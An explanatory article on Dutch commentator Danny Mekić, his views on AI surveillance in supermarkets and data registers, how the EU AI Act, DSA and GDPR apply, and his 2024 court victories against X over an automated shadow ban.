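# Danny Mekić on AI and its regulation in Europe

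## Who Danny Mekić is and which European rules are at issue

Danny Mekić (born 1987) is a Dutch technology entrepreneur, adviser and columnist, and a doctoral candidate in law at Leiden University. He writes about digital surveillance, online platforms and privacy, and in 2024 he won two lawsuits in Amsterdam against X (formerly Twitter). Three European laws bear on his work. The AI Act regulates artificial intelligence, the Digital Services Act (DSA) sets the duties of online platforms towards users and authorities, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. Mekić has relied on the DSA and the GDPR in court. He has written far less about the AI Act, so his opinion of it is harder to establish.

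### Entrepreneur, adviser and doctoral candidate

Mekić worked in business before he studied law. At fifteen he noticed that registering a domain name was needlessly hard, and he founded a company to do it. Later he set up a consultancy, NewTeam. He told this story to NRC, a Dutch national newspaper, in a September 2012 interview that his website reproduces under the title *NRC*. By then he was studying law at the University of Amsterdam and sat on an advisory board of the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science. He had also co-founded G500, a movement of young adults that attached itself to several established parties to renew them from the inside. When something in society or politics bothered him, he said, "I write a letter to a minister, or an opinion piece."

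*Innovations*, an undated page on Mekić's website, lists the airline KLM, the bank ING and the Dutch judiciary among his clients. It also lists the Haaglanden police and the FIOD, the Dutch fiscal investigation service, which he says he advised on digital tracking and investigation techniques "with proper regard for privacy". The page advertises his own business, so it is weak evidence of how much he contributed. It does suggest that he knows investigative technology from its users' perspective and has not treated every use of it as illegitimate.

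He is an external candidate at eLaw, Leiden University's centre for law and digital technologies. Dutch universities usually do not employ external candidates to write their theses. His thesis is about human dignity, the fundamental right to privacy and digital technologies. Eindhoven University of Technology shares the supervision, according to CPDP's *Danny Mekić*, a biography from the organisers of a European conference on privacy and data protection. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, gave him its 2025 Felipe Rodriquez Award for his case against X.

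He still earns part of his living as a speaker. In August 2026 the front page of his website, *Innovation & Technology Expert*, offered companies a lecture on AI and the future of work, among other subjects. He also explains consumer technology on television. The site's *In the Media* page lists appearances on subjects such as Ticketmaster's monopoly and a new European payment system, but none on the AI Act.

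### What he has published, and what is missing

Mekić was the guest columnist for January 2024 at de Volkskrant, a national daily that invites one each month to write for its website on Sundays. His four columns covered AI surveillance at supermarket self-checkouts, basic skills in schools, technology as a source of distrust, and databases of personal data, according to Leiden University's *Danny Mekić guest columnist for de Volkskrant*.

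They are among the thirteen publications from 2022 to 2024 listed on his Leiden University profile page, *Danny Mekic*: six pieces in de Volkskrant, two in the daily Trouw, one in NRC and four in Dutch law journals. He opposed online voting and the abolition of the country's air-raid sirens, and in October 2023 he accused the European Commission of misleading citizens with illegal advertisements. For lawyers, he wrote about the copies of identity documents that financial institutions keep under the Dutch law against money laundering, and about the risk that data from sewage research might be used for other purposes. Most of this work deals with privacy. Artificial intelligence appears in only one of the thirteen titles, that of the supermarket column of 7 January 2024.

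His connection with NRC is limited. The 2012 interview is about him and appeared more than eight years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Leiden lists only one article he wrote for the newspaper, *Amsterdam municipal plan for total control over private vehicles* (Mekić, 2024), published on 20 March 2024. In it, he attacked a plan to slow electric bikes remotely to 15 kilometres per hour in busy places. He argued on practical grounds that riders who already tune their bikes to go faster would disable the system too, so only the law-abiding would slow down. He also objected in principle that the city was paying to develop the technology before deciding whether such control was acceptable. With autonomous vehicles on the way, he feared that governments might go on to restrict routes, destinations and the number of journeys. His argument is about remote control by the state, and he mentions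 neither AI systems in general nor the AI Act.

Leiden's list and Mekić's own site include no NRC column by him on the AI Act, and wider searches found none. One may still exist, because much of his work is in Dutch, NRC keeps many articles behind a paywall, and both Leiden's list and the list on his site are incomplete. Leiden's ends in 2024, and in August 2026 the newest article on the front page of his site was still the one about bicycles. The last newspaper piece in Leiden's list appeared on 21 March 2024, two months before the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, formally adopted the AI Act. Nothing in that list can therefore be his verdict on the law in operation or on the changes that followed in 2026.

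### The AI Act and its tiers of risk

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, trace its structure to European product safety law. The law on toys or lifts mainly regulates the manufacturer, who must make the product safe before selling it. The AI Act similarly places most of its duties on the company that develops a system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). It also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU.

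The Act imposes heavier duties on more dangerous uses of AI. It bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for it in unrelated matters. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, must test and document those systems and make human supervision possible. The main duty for limited-risk systems is transparency, so a chatbot must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. Spam filters and most other systems carry minimal risk, and the Act leaves them largely unregulated.

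*De AI Act*, a factsheet from the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, describes two ways an AI system can count as high-risk under the Act. The first covers AI in products already regulated by the European safety laws listed in Annex I. The second covers sensitive areas listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit and biometric identification. In these areas, a provider can avoid the high-risk duties by showing that its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, unless the system profiles people. Transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants would have to meet both sets of rules.

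The same technique can also fall under different rules depending on who uses it. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* explains that the Act prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, with limited exceptions. That prohibition does not cover shopkeepers, whose cameras fall under other provisions and the GDPR.

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, sees two principles behind these controls. Precaution favours acting before harm occurs, and proportionality limits the burden to what the danger justifies. The controls appeal to businesses because they are predictable, but legislators must foresee the dangerous uses, since a harmful system that appears on no list faces few duties under the Act. A company that engages in a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover,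 whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small firms.

The Act gives few rights to the people whom AI systems affect. Anyone may complain to the supervising authority, and anyone significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems may ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. Otherwise, the Act protects people mostly by imposing duties on companies, and it relies on authorities to enforce those duties.

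### Why ChatGPT led to separate rules for models

When the Commission wrote its proposal in April 2021, it had in mind systems with a recognisable purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and six days later the Council settled its negotiating position on the Act. The chatbot did not fit the scheme well because the same underlying model could write a poem, grade an essay or judge a résumé, and these uses belong in different tiers.

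AlgoSoc's *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), an essay from a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, called the risk-based approach too limited for such systems. Wang (2023), in *AI-assisted consumer*, objected that the draft left out general-purpose AI, shifted obligations inappropriately and did too little for transparency. Where the obligations fall matters in practice because, if the rules cover only the final use, a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model must answer for a model it did not train and cannot fully inspect.

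The legislators kept the tiers and added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. A provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If the model has "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities could cause large-scale harm, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. ChatGPT's provider therefore has a duty of openness towards the chatbot's users and must also follow the rules for the model behind it. The Commission's AI Office supervises the models.

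Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, consider this a shift from reacting to technology towards anticipating it, but they doubt whether the rules are enforceable, democratically legitimate and durable. Their doubt has some historical basis, since the legislators wrote the anticipatory rules in reaction to a product that had surprised them.

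### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act was designed to apply in stages. In November 2025, before the main duties for high-risk systems had begun, the European Commission proposed delaying them in its *Voorstel voor een Verordening van het Europees Parlement en de Raad* (2025), partly because the technical standards that set out how companies can comply were late. The Commission wanted the duties to start once such support was available, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The legislators preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan for.

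The result was the Digital Omnibus on AI (*digitale omnibus inzake AI*, 2026) from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, about five weeks before the first of the postponed duties would have started.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
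| High-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus tightened the Act in one respect, with a new ban on AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), which faults the Act for overregulating high-risk systems, called the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" and concluded that Brussels had only gained time. That may be a fair description for providers, but job applicants rejected by software must wait sixteen months longer than originally planned for the Act's protection.

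### What the DSA and the GDPR give an individual

The DSA has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024. When a platform removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms, it must give the user specific reasons and state whether it used automated means. The user can contest the decision through the platform's own complaints procedure, before an independent dispute body or in court. These rights matter most for shadow bans, in which a platform makes an account or its posts harder to find without telling the user, because users can hardly contest a restriction they don't know about.

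The GDPR, in force across the EU since 2018, lets people ask any organisation whether it holds data about them, obtain a copy and learn what it uses the data for. They can have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, data erased. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A person can complain to the national data protection authority or go directly to court, as Mekić did. Leiden University's *Danny Mekić is 'Mr. of the Week'* (2024) reports that he invoked the DSA because X failed to communicate about a shadow ban on his account, and the GDPR because it failed to comply with his request for access to his data.

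## What he argues about AI, surveillance and fundamental rights

Mekić made his most detailed argument about AI in a column about supermarkets, almost seven months before the AI Act entered into force. His three other columns for de Volkskrant that month help explain why a checkout camera worried him so much.

### The self-checkout argument

The title of the column, published on 7 January 2024, accuses supermarkets of wanting to "steal" their customers' privacy to raise profits. Citing researchers at the University of Leicester, Mekić writes that self-scanning turns one in three loyal customers into petty thieves because it gives them excuses. They can blame a barcode that did not scan properly, or see the stolen item as payment for doing the cashier's work.

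He thinks shops keep installing these checkouts anyway to save on wages. A customer who steals now and then costs less than a cashier, so shops tolerate theft as part of the business model. When they understaff the ordinary tills, the queues grow and more customers scan for themselves, which allows the shops to dismiss more cashiers. The police have to deal with the thefts. Joost Sneller, a member of parliament for the liberal party D66, had complained that week that the police were providing security for retailers at the taxpayer's expense.

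Shops turn to AI when they want to reduce theft without rehiring staff. Eelco Hos, a retail expert, had proposed using cameras and image recognition to track what each customer takes. He also described a "more repressive" version, which photographs customers who fail to scan something and sends the pictures to staff. Mekić objects that suspicion would replace the trust between shopkeeper and customer. He also fears that a society that accepts AI surveillance for profit will find it harder to refuse it elsewhere. He imagines supermarkets asking for a passport at the door, with facial recognition for customers who want to skip the queue.

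The obvious alternative is to bring back cashiers. Mekić only hints at this in the column, but Leiden University's summary of it states explicitly that staffed tills can also reduce shoplifting. This matters legally, although he does not develop the point, because a shop that relies on its own interests under the GDPR must show that it needs the personal data it collects, which is harder when a less intrusive measure would work.

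### How well the evidence supports him

The police recorded 39,800 shoplifting cases in 2019 and 45,310 in 2023, according to *De klant is koning?*, an article in the Dutch opinion magazine Wynia's Week. The 2023 figure was 12% higher than in 2022 and about 14% higher than before the pandemic. Self-checkouts are only one possible cause of the rise. *Buiten beeld*, a Dutch report on shoplifting and retailers' defences against it, also examines inflation and the availability of shop staff.

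The claim about one in three customers is less certain. Merel Haisma, writing for the Dutch broadcaster EO, says one in ten customers "forget" to scan something. The two figures may measure different things, and some people really do forget. Mekić's argument would still hold at the lower figure, because it depends only on self-scanning increasing losses.

Mekić has more trouble showing that theft at self-checkouts is profitable for supermarkets. Jumbo, one of the largest Dutch supermarket chains, estimated that thieves had taken about €100 million worth of goods in 2023. Its net profit in 2022 was €80 million, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *AI is going to play big role in supermarket* (2024), an article on a Dutch website for privacy professionals. Losses that large give Jumbo a strong reason to stop theft, but its estimate covers all theft, not just the thefts that self-checkouts add,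 which would have to be compared with the wages they save. DutchNews' *Self-scan checkouts are the new supermarket scourge* (2024) also names labour costs as a motive, but a motive does not show that the savings exceed the losses. Mekić's best evidence is an admission by the supermarket group Ahold that thefts at self-checkouts are profitable. He also mentions that Vomar, a smaller chain, had put its self-scanning experiments on hold, which suggests that self-scanning is not profitable for every chain.

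A retailer could answer that saving on wages is only one reason to install self-checkouts. PONT Data&Privacy reports that many customers choose a shop because it has them, and that the machines free floor space and let employees fill shelves. Mekić's point about queues partly answers this, since customers who scan to avoid a long wait have not necessarily chosen freely. His point is weaker for a shop that keeps enough staffed tills open.

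The retailer could also argue that honest customers would be better off with cameras than with the present controls. Jumbo already carried out random checks and kept risk profiles of customers with loyalty cards. Mekić complains that an opaque algorithm selects customers who walk "too slowly", who then have to empty their bags. A camera that reacts only to an unscanned item might spare most of them the search. Hos said that such a system could block the scanner and ask the customer to scan everything. He considered the legal basis sound and the data too well anonymised for use in a police report. He may be right about a system that only issues reminders, but a photograph that helps staff find a particular customer is not anonymous.

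Dutch shops have since added several kinds of monitoring. DIT, an EO current affairs site, describes bodycams and smart cameras that alert employees to "suspicious behaviour". In Britain, Sainsbury's replays footage to customers who have missed an item. These are examples of surveillance growing within shops, but not of it spreading to the rest of life, which is the more serious part of Mekić's warning about the precedent.

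### The same camera under the AI Act

Mekić does not discuss the AI Act in the column, so what follows applies the law to his example and is not his argument. How the law applies depends on what the camera does.

**(a) Spotting unscanned goods.** The Act neither bans this use of AI nor lists it as high-risk, so the GDPR mainly governs it. If the images show recognisable customers, the shop needs a legal basis for using them, must inform people and may not keep the footage longer than necessary. The European Commission's *AI-wet*, an official overview of the Act, lists a related ban on predicting that a particular person will commit a crime. That ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, whereas the camera observes an unscanned bottle of wine directly. Risk profiles of loyalty-card holders would deserve closer scrutiny if AI produced them from personal characteristics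 alone.

**(b) Matching faces to a list of suspects** is high-risk. The European Commission gives identifying a shoplifter after the event as an example of a high-risk application. The ban on live facial recognition by the police could apply only if the shop ran the system on their behalf. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the provider's duties until 2 December 2027.

Until then, the main protection against face matching is the GDPR, which in principle prohibits using biometric data to identify people. Dutch law makes an exception where this is necessary for authentication or security, and a supermarket would have to show that ordinary theft justifies scanning every customer's face. How the shop obtained its list also matters, because the AI Act bans systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras.

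**(c) Inferring emotion.** The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban doesn't cover customers, so software that looks for nervousness in their faces is high-risk but legal under the Act. The shop may not use the same software on the employee who supervises the self-checkouts. The GDPR applies in both cases.

The system Hos proposed falls under (a), unless it also recognises faces. Mekić therefore criticised a use of AI that the Act barely restricts. He objects to the profit motive and the gradual loss of trust, but neither affects how the Act classifies a system. Anyone who wanted to stop such cameras for his reasons would have to rely on the GDPR or persuade a legislature to pass stricter rules.

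### Skills, trust and databases

The second column, *Give kids more digital skills?*, is about dependence on technology companies. Mekić writes that Dutch children have the best digital skills in Europe but are among the worst readers in the developed world. He disagrees with Mariëlle Paul, then the minister for primary and secondary education, who considered digital skills "at least" as important as reading, writing and arithmetic. He argues that the basic skills come first, because people with low literacy are three times more likely to have poor digital skills. He says they also depend on companies that offer them a simplified picture of the world in exchange for their data. He links this dependence to disinformation, polarisation and, eventually, authoritarian politics.

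Later evidence supports the concern about reading. One third of Dutch 15-year-olds read below the basic level, according to IO+'s *Kilometers wide, centimeters deep* (2026), which reports the views of the OECD's education researcher Andreas Schleicher. The causal claims are harder to defend. Poverty or poor schooling could explain why the same people lack both kinds of skill, and Mekić offers no evidence that lessons in digital skills displaced lessons in reading. His remedy, to put the devices away for a while and teach children to read, write and count, does not depend on the claim about displaced lessons.

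The third column, *Rebuilding trust? Stop spreading distrust first*, extends the complaint about supermarkets to digital technology in general. Mekić observes that Dutch citizens trust the government and each other less. According to Leiden University's summary of his argument, digital technology can increase this distrust, which damages cooperation and leads to antisocial behaviour and conflict. He therefore asks people who introduce a digital tool to consider how it affects social relations as well as whether it performs its task. For a checkout camera, that would mean considering the effect on honest customers who know a machine is watching them.

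Official figures support half of his premise. In 2025 only 21% of people aged fifteen and over had a high or fair degree of trust in politicians, the lowest share since the survey began in 2012, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012*. Eight months before the column, DutchNews' *The Dutch have less trust in politicians but more in each other* (2023) reported that trust between citizens had increased. Statistics Netherlands' *Well-being ‘here and now’* shows that it fell in 2025, which is closer to his description. The role of technology remains uncertain. Trust in politicians peaked in 2020, at the start of the pandemic, when people were moving much of their lives online, so digitalisation alone cannot explain its rise and fall.

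In the last column, *‘Nie wieder’ also means*, Mekić recounts how a resistance group disguised as policemen set fire to Amsterdam's population register on 27 March 1943. The register held the details of 70,000 Jews, and the fire brigade deliberately took its time. Mekić concludes that the danger of a database depends on who may control it later, however harmless its original purpose. He applies "nie wieder", German for "never again", to such registers. He argues that people who say they have nothing to hide are assuming that the government will remain benign.

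He then lists forms of surveillance that the Netherlands has introduced since. Campsites use facial recognition, municipalities scan number plates and track phones through their Wi-Fi signals, and landlords watch tenants with drones. He adds the EU's plan to require fingerprints and face scans from travellers, and the Commission's proposal to scan private messages. An occupier with modern records would have more sensitive data about far more people, and the resistance could not burn those records as it could paper files.

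His alternatives again rely on people. He wants "more cops instead of more cameras" and more municipal enforcement officers instead of scanning cars. He also wants databases reduced to a manageable and useful size. He calls for action against "hate algorithms" instead of against anonymity, which is the closest he comes in the columns to demanding that an algorithm be regulated.

The historical argument is powerful because it does not depend on predicting which government will turn bad. However, it also applies to databases that states need. A population register is dangerous in the hands of an occupier, but a modern state can hardly organise elections or pay pensions without one. Mekić allows for this by asking for smaller databases rather than none, yet he gives no test for deciding which ones are worth the risk.

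His evidence that surveillance fails is thin as well. He cites the American law professor Geoffrey Stone for the claim that the US secret services never prevented an attack with the data they had collected for years. Stone sat on the panel that reviewed American surveillance in 2013, and his well-known finding concerned the bulk collection of telephone records. It is weak evidence on whether cameras deter burglars. More police officers would also cost money and can also intrude on people's lives.

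### His direct statements on AI

Mekić's recorded remarks on AI are brief, apart from the supermarket column. In the column on basic skills, he mocks technology optimists who ask a chatbot why anyone should take swimming lessons when video lessons exist. His target is reliance on technology, and he proposes no rule for chatbots.

His website's front page, *Innovation & Technology Expert*, advertises a lecture with the claim that "the more we rely on AI, the more our own skills atrophy". According to the description, as human input deteriorates, so does the output of AI. He promises to explain how people and machines can strengthen each other instead. The claim about skills extends the worry of his 2024 column from children to everyone who uses AI. Another lecture covers "AI arms races" and disputes over data sovereignty, which he believes are changing the global order. These undated texts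 are meant to attract clients, and the second describes a contest without recommending a European strategy.

No dated text or interview found so far contains his views on the AI Act, risk-based regulation, the regulation of generative AI or foundation models, or Europe's position relative to the United States and China.

The most recent newspaper article known to carry Mekić's name does not fill the gap. *Wat te doen in tijden van polarisatie?* (Candan, Duivestein and colleagues, 2025), which de Volkskrant published on 1 January 2025, is a joint piece by nine writers about what to do in times of polarisation.

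### Innovation and rights in the Dutch debate

Mekić presents himself as a supporter of innovation. In October 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance, he argued in *Technology should work for us, not rule us* that society can make full use of technology only if people continue to trust it. He said the government was responsible for securing that trust. On this view, protecting rights helps innovation, because people who expect their devices to spy on them will use them less. His last column of January 2024 ends with the hope that technology will be "our ally, not our observing guardian".

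On 21 December 2023, less than two weeks after EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act, NRC published *Nederland moet doen wat de EU nalaat*, an opinion article by the media scholar José van Dijck and the law professors Corien Prins and Natali Helberger (2023). They called on the Netherlands to protect citizens against AI where the EU was failing to do so. Mekić's supermarket column appeared seventeen days later and described a use of AI for which the Act offers customers little protection. He shares their concern for citizens, but he addressed the conduct of shops and did not propose a national law.

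EU law limits what a national law could do. The AI Act aims for uniform rules across the EU and generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems. But the GDPR lets them set further conditions for the use of biometric data, so the Netherlands could restrict face matching in shops more easily than it could ban cameras that only look at groceries.

By 2026 the debate had shifted towards Europe's economic weakness. In a 2024 report, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had concluded that Europe needed more investment and fewer rules, and had named the GDPR as one of the obstacles. He reported that European companies store up to 26% less data than comparable American ones. Ot van Daalen, a lawyer and researcher at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, replies in *Europa moet uit het AI-slop* (2026) that this figure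 means little without knowing which data the companies lack and what they would do with them.

He nevertheless accepts that Europe has fallen behind and considers that dangerous. Chinese chatbots' answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre contain at best half the truth. American companies could withdraw their models under political pressure, as Microsoft did with its services to the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Europe therefore needs its own models and the data to train them.

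The Commission's answer disappointed him. His article covers three changes to the GDPR proposed in the general Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The first would change the definition of personal data, mostly by writing existing case law into the regulation, and the member states' governments soon removed it. The second would confirm that companies may train AI on personal data under certain conditions, which the European privacy regulators had already broadly accepted. He thought only the third would add much, because it would create an exception for training on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Van Daalen concludes that the rules may never have been the real problem. He wants governments to invest heavily in open, public European models with fundamental rights built into the technology. He also suggests that the law could make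 training easier on condition that the resulting models are freely available.

Mekić and van Daalen both reject the idea that rights and innovation are simply opposed, and both dislike dependence on foreign technology companies. They differ most over data. Van Daalen finds the GDPR's rules on sensitive data too rigid for training AI, while Mekić uses the Amsterdam register to show what a record of people's religion or descent can lead to. The two positions can coexist, because people don't compile training sets to look up addresses. But van Daalen starts from what Europe must build, which Mekić writes almost nothing about in his columns.

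In Leiden University's *EU wants to limit influence of Big Tech and strengthen its own sector* (2026), the constitutional lawyer Reijer Passchier describes the problem such a programme would have to solve. He speaks of a "digital emergency" because governments and organisations are buying more cloud services and AI from American companies even as they become more aware of the risks. Two years earlier, Mekić had described a similar dependence among people who cannot read well enough to do without the companies' help. He proposed better schooling for them, which would do little to reduce a ministry's dependence on its American cloud provider.

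## Enforcement: his criticism of the Commission and his cases against X

### The Commission's advertisements

In October 2023 Mekić accused the European Commission of breaking rules that it enforces against others. The dispute began with a law the Commission had proposed in May 2022 against child sexual abuse material online. According to Euronews (2023), the law would let national authorities require digital services to scan their users' communications, including encrypted messages, for abuse material and attempts to groom children. Children's rights organisations supported the plan, while digital rights groups called it mass surveillance.

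Mekić sided with the digital rights groups. In *Undermining Democracy*, the English version of an article that de Volkskrant published on 13 October 2023, he wrote that AI cannot detect crime accurately and would report millions of innocent people as suspects. He added that criminals would delete the apps or move to the dark web. The claim about accuracy is one of his few direct claims about AI. He uses it to oppose a surveillance law and proposes no rule for AI systems in general.

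Most of the article is about how the Commission promoted the plan. On 14 September 2023 it emerged that the proposal lacked enough support in the Council of the EU. A day later the Commission began a paid campaign on X in the Netherlands, Sweden, Belgium, Finland, Slovenia, Portugal and the Czech Republic. According to leaked minutes of the Council meeting, these countries did not want to vote for the text. The advertisements drew more than four million views.

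Mekić reconstructed the audience for the Commission's advertisements from the targeting settings that X publishes. The Commission had excluded people interested in Julian Assange, in "nexit" or "brexit", and in politicians and parties such as Viktor Orbán, Nigel Farage and the German AfD. It had also excluded people interested in Christianity, which he could not explain. X's algorithm then searched the remaining users for those most likely to respond well. Critics of the plan would therefore seldom see the advertisements, let alone contradict them.

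He argued that this amounted to targeting by political and religious belief, which X's own advertising policy, the DSA and the GDPR all forbid. But the DSA provision he cites, Article 26(3), binds the platform that shows the advertisement, so X would have breached it even though the Commission chose the settings. EU institutions are also covered by their own data protection regulation, which is largely similar to the GDPR, instead of the GDPR itself. Neither point clears the Commission, but the second explains why the matter ended up with the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions.

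Mekić also called the campaign misleading. According to noyb, an Austrian digital rights group, one advertisement claimed that 95% of Dutch people considered detecting child abuse online at least as important as their online privacy. The Commission's pollsters had not told respondents about the drawbacks. Mekić cites two other polls that highlighted the drawbacks and found virtually no support. Those polls may have biased the answers the other way, so together the surveys are better evidence of how wording affects answers than of what Europeans want.

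Civil society groups cited Mekić's research that month in an open letter, ARTICLE 19's *Concerns that Commission is giving privileged access to AI industry* (2023). The Dutch liberal MEP Sophia in 't Veld raised the matter with the Commission in a priority question, *The Commission’s microtargeting campaign on X about its controversial chat control proposal* (2023). In November, noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a Dutch user.

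The supervisor decided that complaint in December 2024. It found that the Commission had illegally used sensitive data about people's political views, according to TechRadar's *Targeting citizens based on their political views is illegal*. It issued only a reprimand. Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data, watchdog finds* (2024) reported the objection that the supervisor could have banned such targeting. The Commission replied that it took note of the decision on its campaign "to raise awareness" and would assess it. Mekić had thus been right about data protection. The supervisor had no power to judge whether the campaign was disinformation, and his link between the seven countries and the failed vote remains a plausible inference from the timing.

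### What set off the shadow ban

On the day the article appeared, other users told Mekić that they could no longer find him on X. He added a note to the online version saying that X had censored him after publication and that he did not know on whose behalf. Universiteit Leiden's *Danny Mekić and X back in court* (2025) places the ban shortly after he posted about his article. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, writes that in the post at issue he had accused the Commission of spreading misleading information.

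The court papers contradict both. According to the Amsterdam District Court's GDPR order of 4 July 2024 (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024), X restricted the account on 11 October because of a post he had written that day, two days before the article came out. In the post he quoted a privacy scholar's remark that the chats of hundreds of millions of people would soon be scanned to find a relatively small number of criminals. He also linked to a report by the public broadcaster NOS whose headline contained the word *kinderporno*, which X's detection system flagged. The court took this explanation from X and did not examine the detection system. But the dates fit, X's lawyers denied acting on a tip, and Mekić produced no evidence of another cause.

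In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) could think of no better warning about the proposed law, since a filter against child abuse material had hidden a lawyer's criticism of such filters. The example is apt, but one error does not show how often such errors occur, and the scanning the Commission had in mind would use more advanced technology than a search for suspicious words.

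X lifted the restriction on 16 October after a further review, but did not tell him about the restriction or its removal. By then he had asked for his personal data and written to X several times. An automatic reply on 15 October referred him to the Help Center. On 24 October the court received his small claim under the DSA, and in November he began a separate case under the GDPR. In an email of 14 November, X said only that its automated systems "may" restrict posts associated with child sexual exploitation, with safeguards for journalists and researchers. X's lawyers first identified the post, and admitted that it had broken no rule, on 12 January 2024.

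On 16 October, Mekić had also asked a regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), to act against X. The published refusal, ACM's *Afwijzing handhavingsverzoek* (2024), omits the applicant's name, but two members of parliament later attributed the request to him. The DSA had bound the largest platforms since August 2023, but in March 2024 the Dutch parliament had still not passed the law that would allow ACM to enforce it. ACM added that it had received only a few similar complaints, that X had already lifted the ban and that a court was considering the matter. It had offered to let him withdraw the request because a refusal might weaken his position in court, but he declined.

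### The judgment under the DSA

Mekić argued his case without a lawyer under the European Small Claims Procedure, a simplified route for cross-border claims of up to €5,000. X objected that the claim was not small, because setting up a proper contact point would cost far more than that. On 5 July 2024 the Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled that only the value of the individual's own claim counts. Otherwise hardly anyone could use the procedure against a large company, since any defeat may have costly effects for the company elsewhere.

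The judge first considered X's contract with Mekić, who paid for a Premium account. During the restriction, X left him out of search suggestions, kept his posts out of search results and did not show them to people who did not follow him. X argued that the main functions had kept working and that its terms allowed it to change or stop paid services at any time, for any reason. The judge considered those terms unfair to consumers and therefore not binding on Mekić. Fighting child abuse material could justify intervention, but his post contained none, and the fact that an automated system had made the mistake did not excuse X. The judge awarded Mekić the $1.87 he had asked for as compensation for the breach of contract, which was the price of the days on which he did not get the full service.

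X argued that the duty to give reasons, in Article 17 of the DSA, did not apply because it had restricted an account rather than specific information. The judge rejected this because hiding the whole account also hides the posts in it. None of X's three messages met the standard. The first contained no reasons. X could not prove that the second had arrived, and it was too general anyway. The third contained no information about how to contest the decision. X also argued that it could not be expected to write such explanations at its scale, but the judge replied that the DSA places heavier duties on large platforms.

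Even so, Mekić got no remedy under Article 17, although the judge's reasoning found that X had breached it. The judge refused to declare X's conduct unlawful or to order a fuller explanation, because Mekić had by then learned from the proceedings why X had hidden him, and he had claimed no harm from the breach. Golunova writes that the court "declared" a violation, but the only declaration in the decision concerns the contract. Leerssen describes the $1.87 as the first award of damages under the DSA, which is an overstatement for the same reason. On this approach, a company that ignored Article 17 until someone sued, and then explained itself, would avoid an order.

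Mekić won more under Article 12, which requires platforms to offer a contact point where users can reach them quickly and directly, and to let users choose a means of communication that is not purely automated. The Court of Amsterdam held that an email address with standard replies was not enough. It gave X two weeks to provide a working contact point or pay a penalty of €100 a day, up to €100,000. The order covered only Mekić, because he could not claim on behalf of other users.

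### The order to open the files

A day earlier, another judge of the same court had decided the GDPR case, the more consequential of the two. Mekić had asked X for all the personal data it held about him, including anything on the restriction, and X had referred him to its privacy policy. The Rechtbank Amsterdam found this answer useless for the purpose of such a request, which is to let people check whether a company has handled their data correctly and lawfully. It ruled that X had to give him a complete copy of the data, with enough context to understand it, and name the third parties with whom it had shared the data.

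The judge then considered whether the decision was automated. X argued that it was not, because people had set the parameters of its detection system. But people design every such system, so by that standard almost no decision would be automated. The judge looked instead at the moment of the decision, when no human had been involved. The GDPR also requires that the decision affect the person significantly. Mekić used the account for his work, and being linked to child abuse could have had serious consequences, such as a report to the American organisation that collects such cases. X denied having made a report, and the judge found no evidence that it had, but still took the risk into account.

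X should therefore have told Mekić about the restriction when it imposed it, and it owed him an explanation of the factors behind the decision. He had not asked for the underlying algorithm, and the judge observed that the right of access would not have entitled him to it. The judge did not blame X for restricting the account while it investigated. This ruling was milder than the next day's judgment, in which the restriction itself was ruled a breach of contract.

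X also suggested that Mekić, as a journalist and doctoral researcher in automated decision-making, might want to write about its systems, but the judge saw no abuse in that. X invoked trade secrets too, but so generally that the judge could not tell which data would reveal which secret. X had to hand over its reputation scores and labels and Mekić's entries in Guano, an internal log of every action taken on an account. He did not get access to a "blacklist", because he could not show that X had put him on one. The judge set a penalty of €4,000 a day for non-compliance because X had given little sign of taking its obligations seriously.

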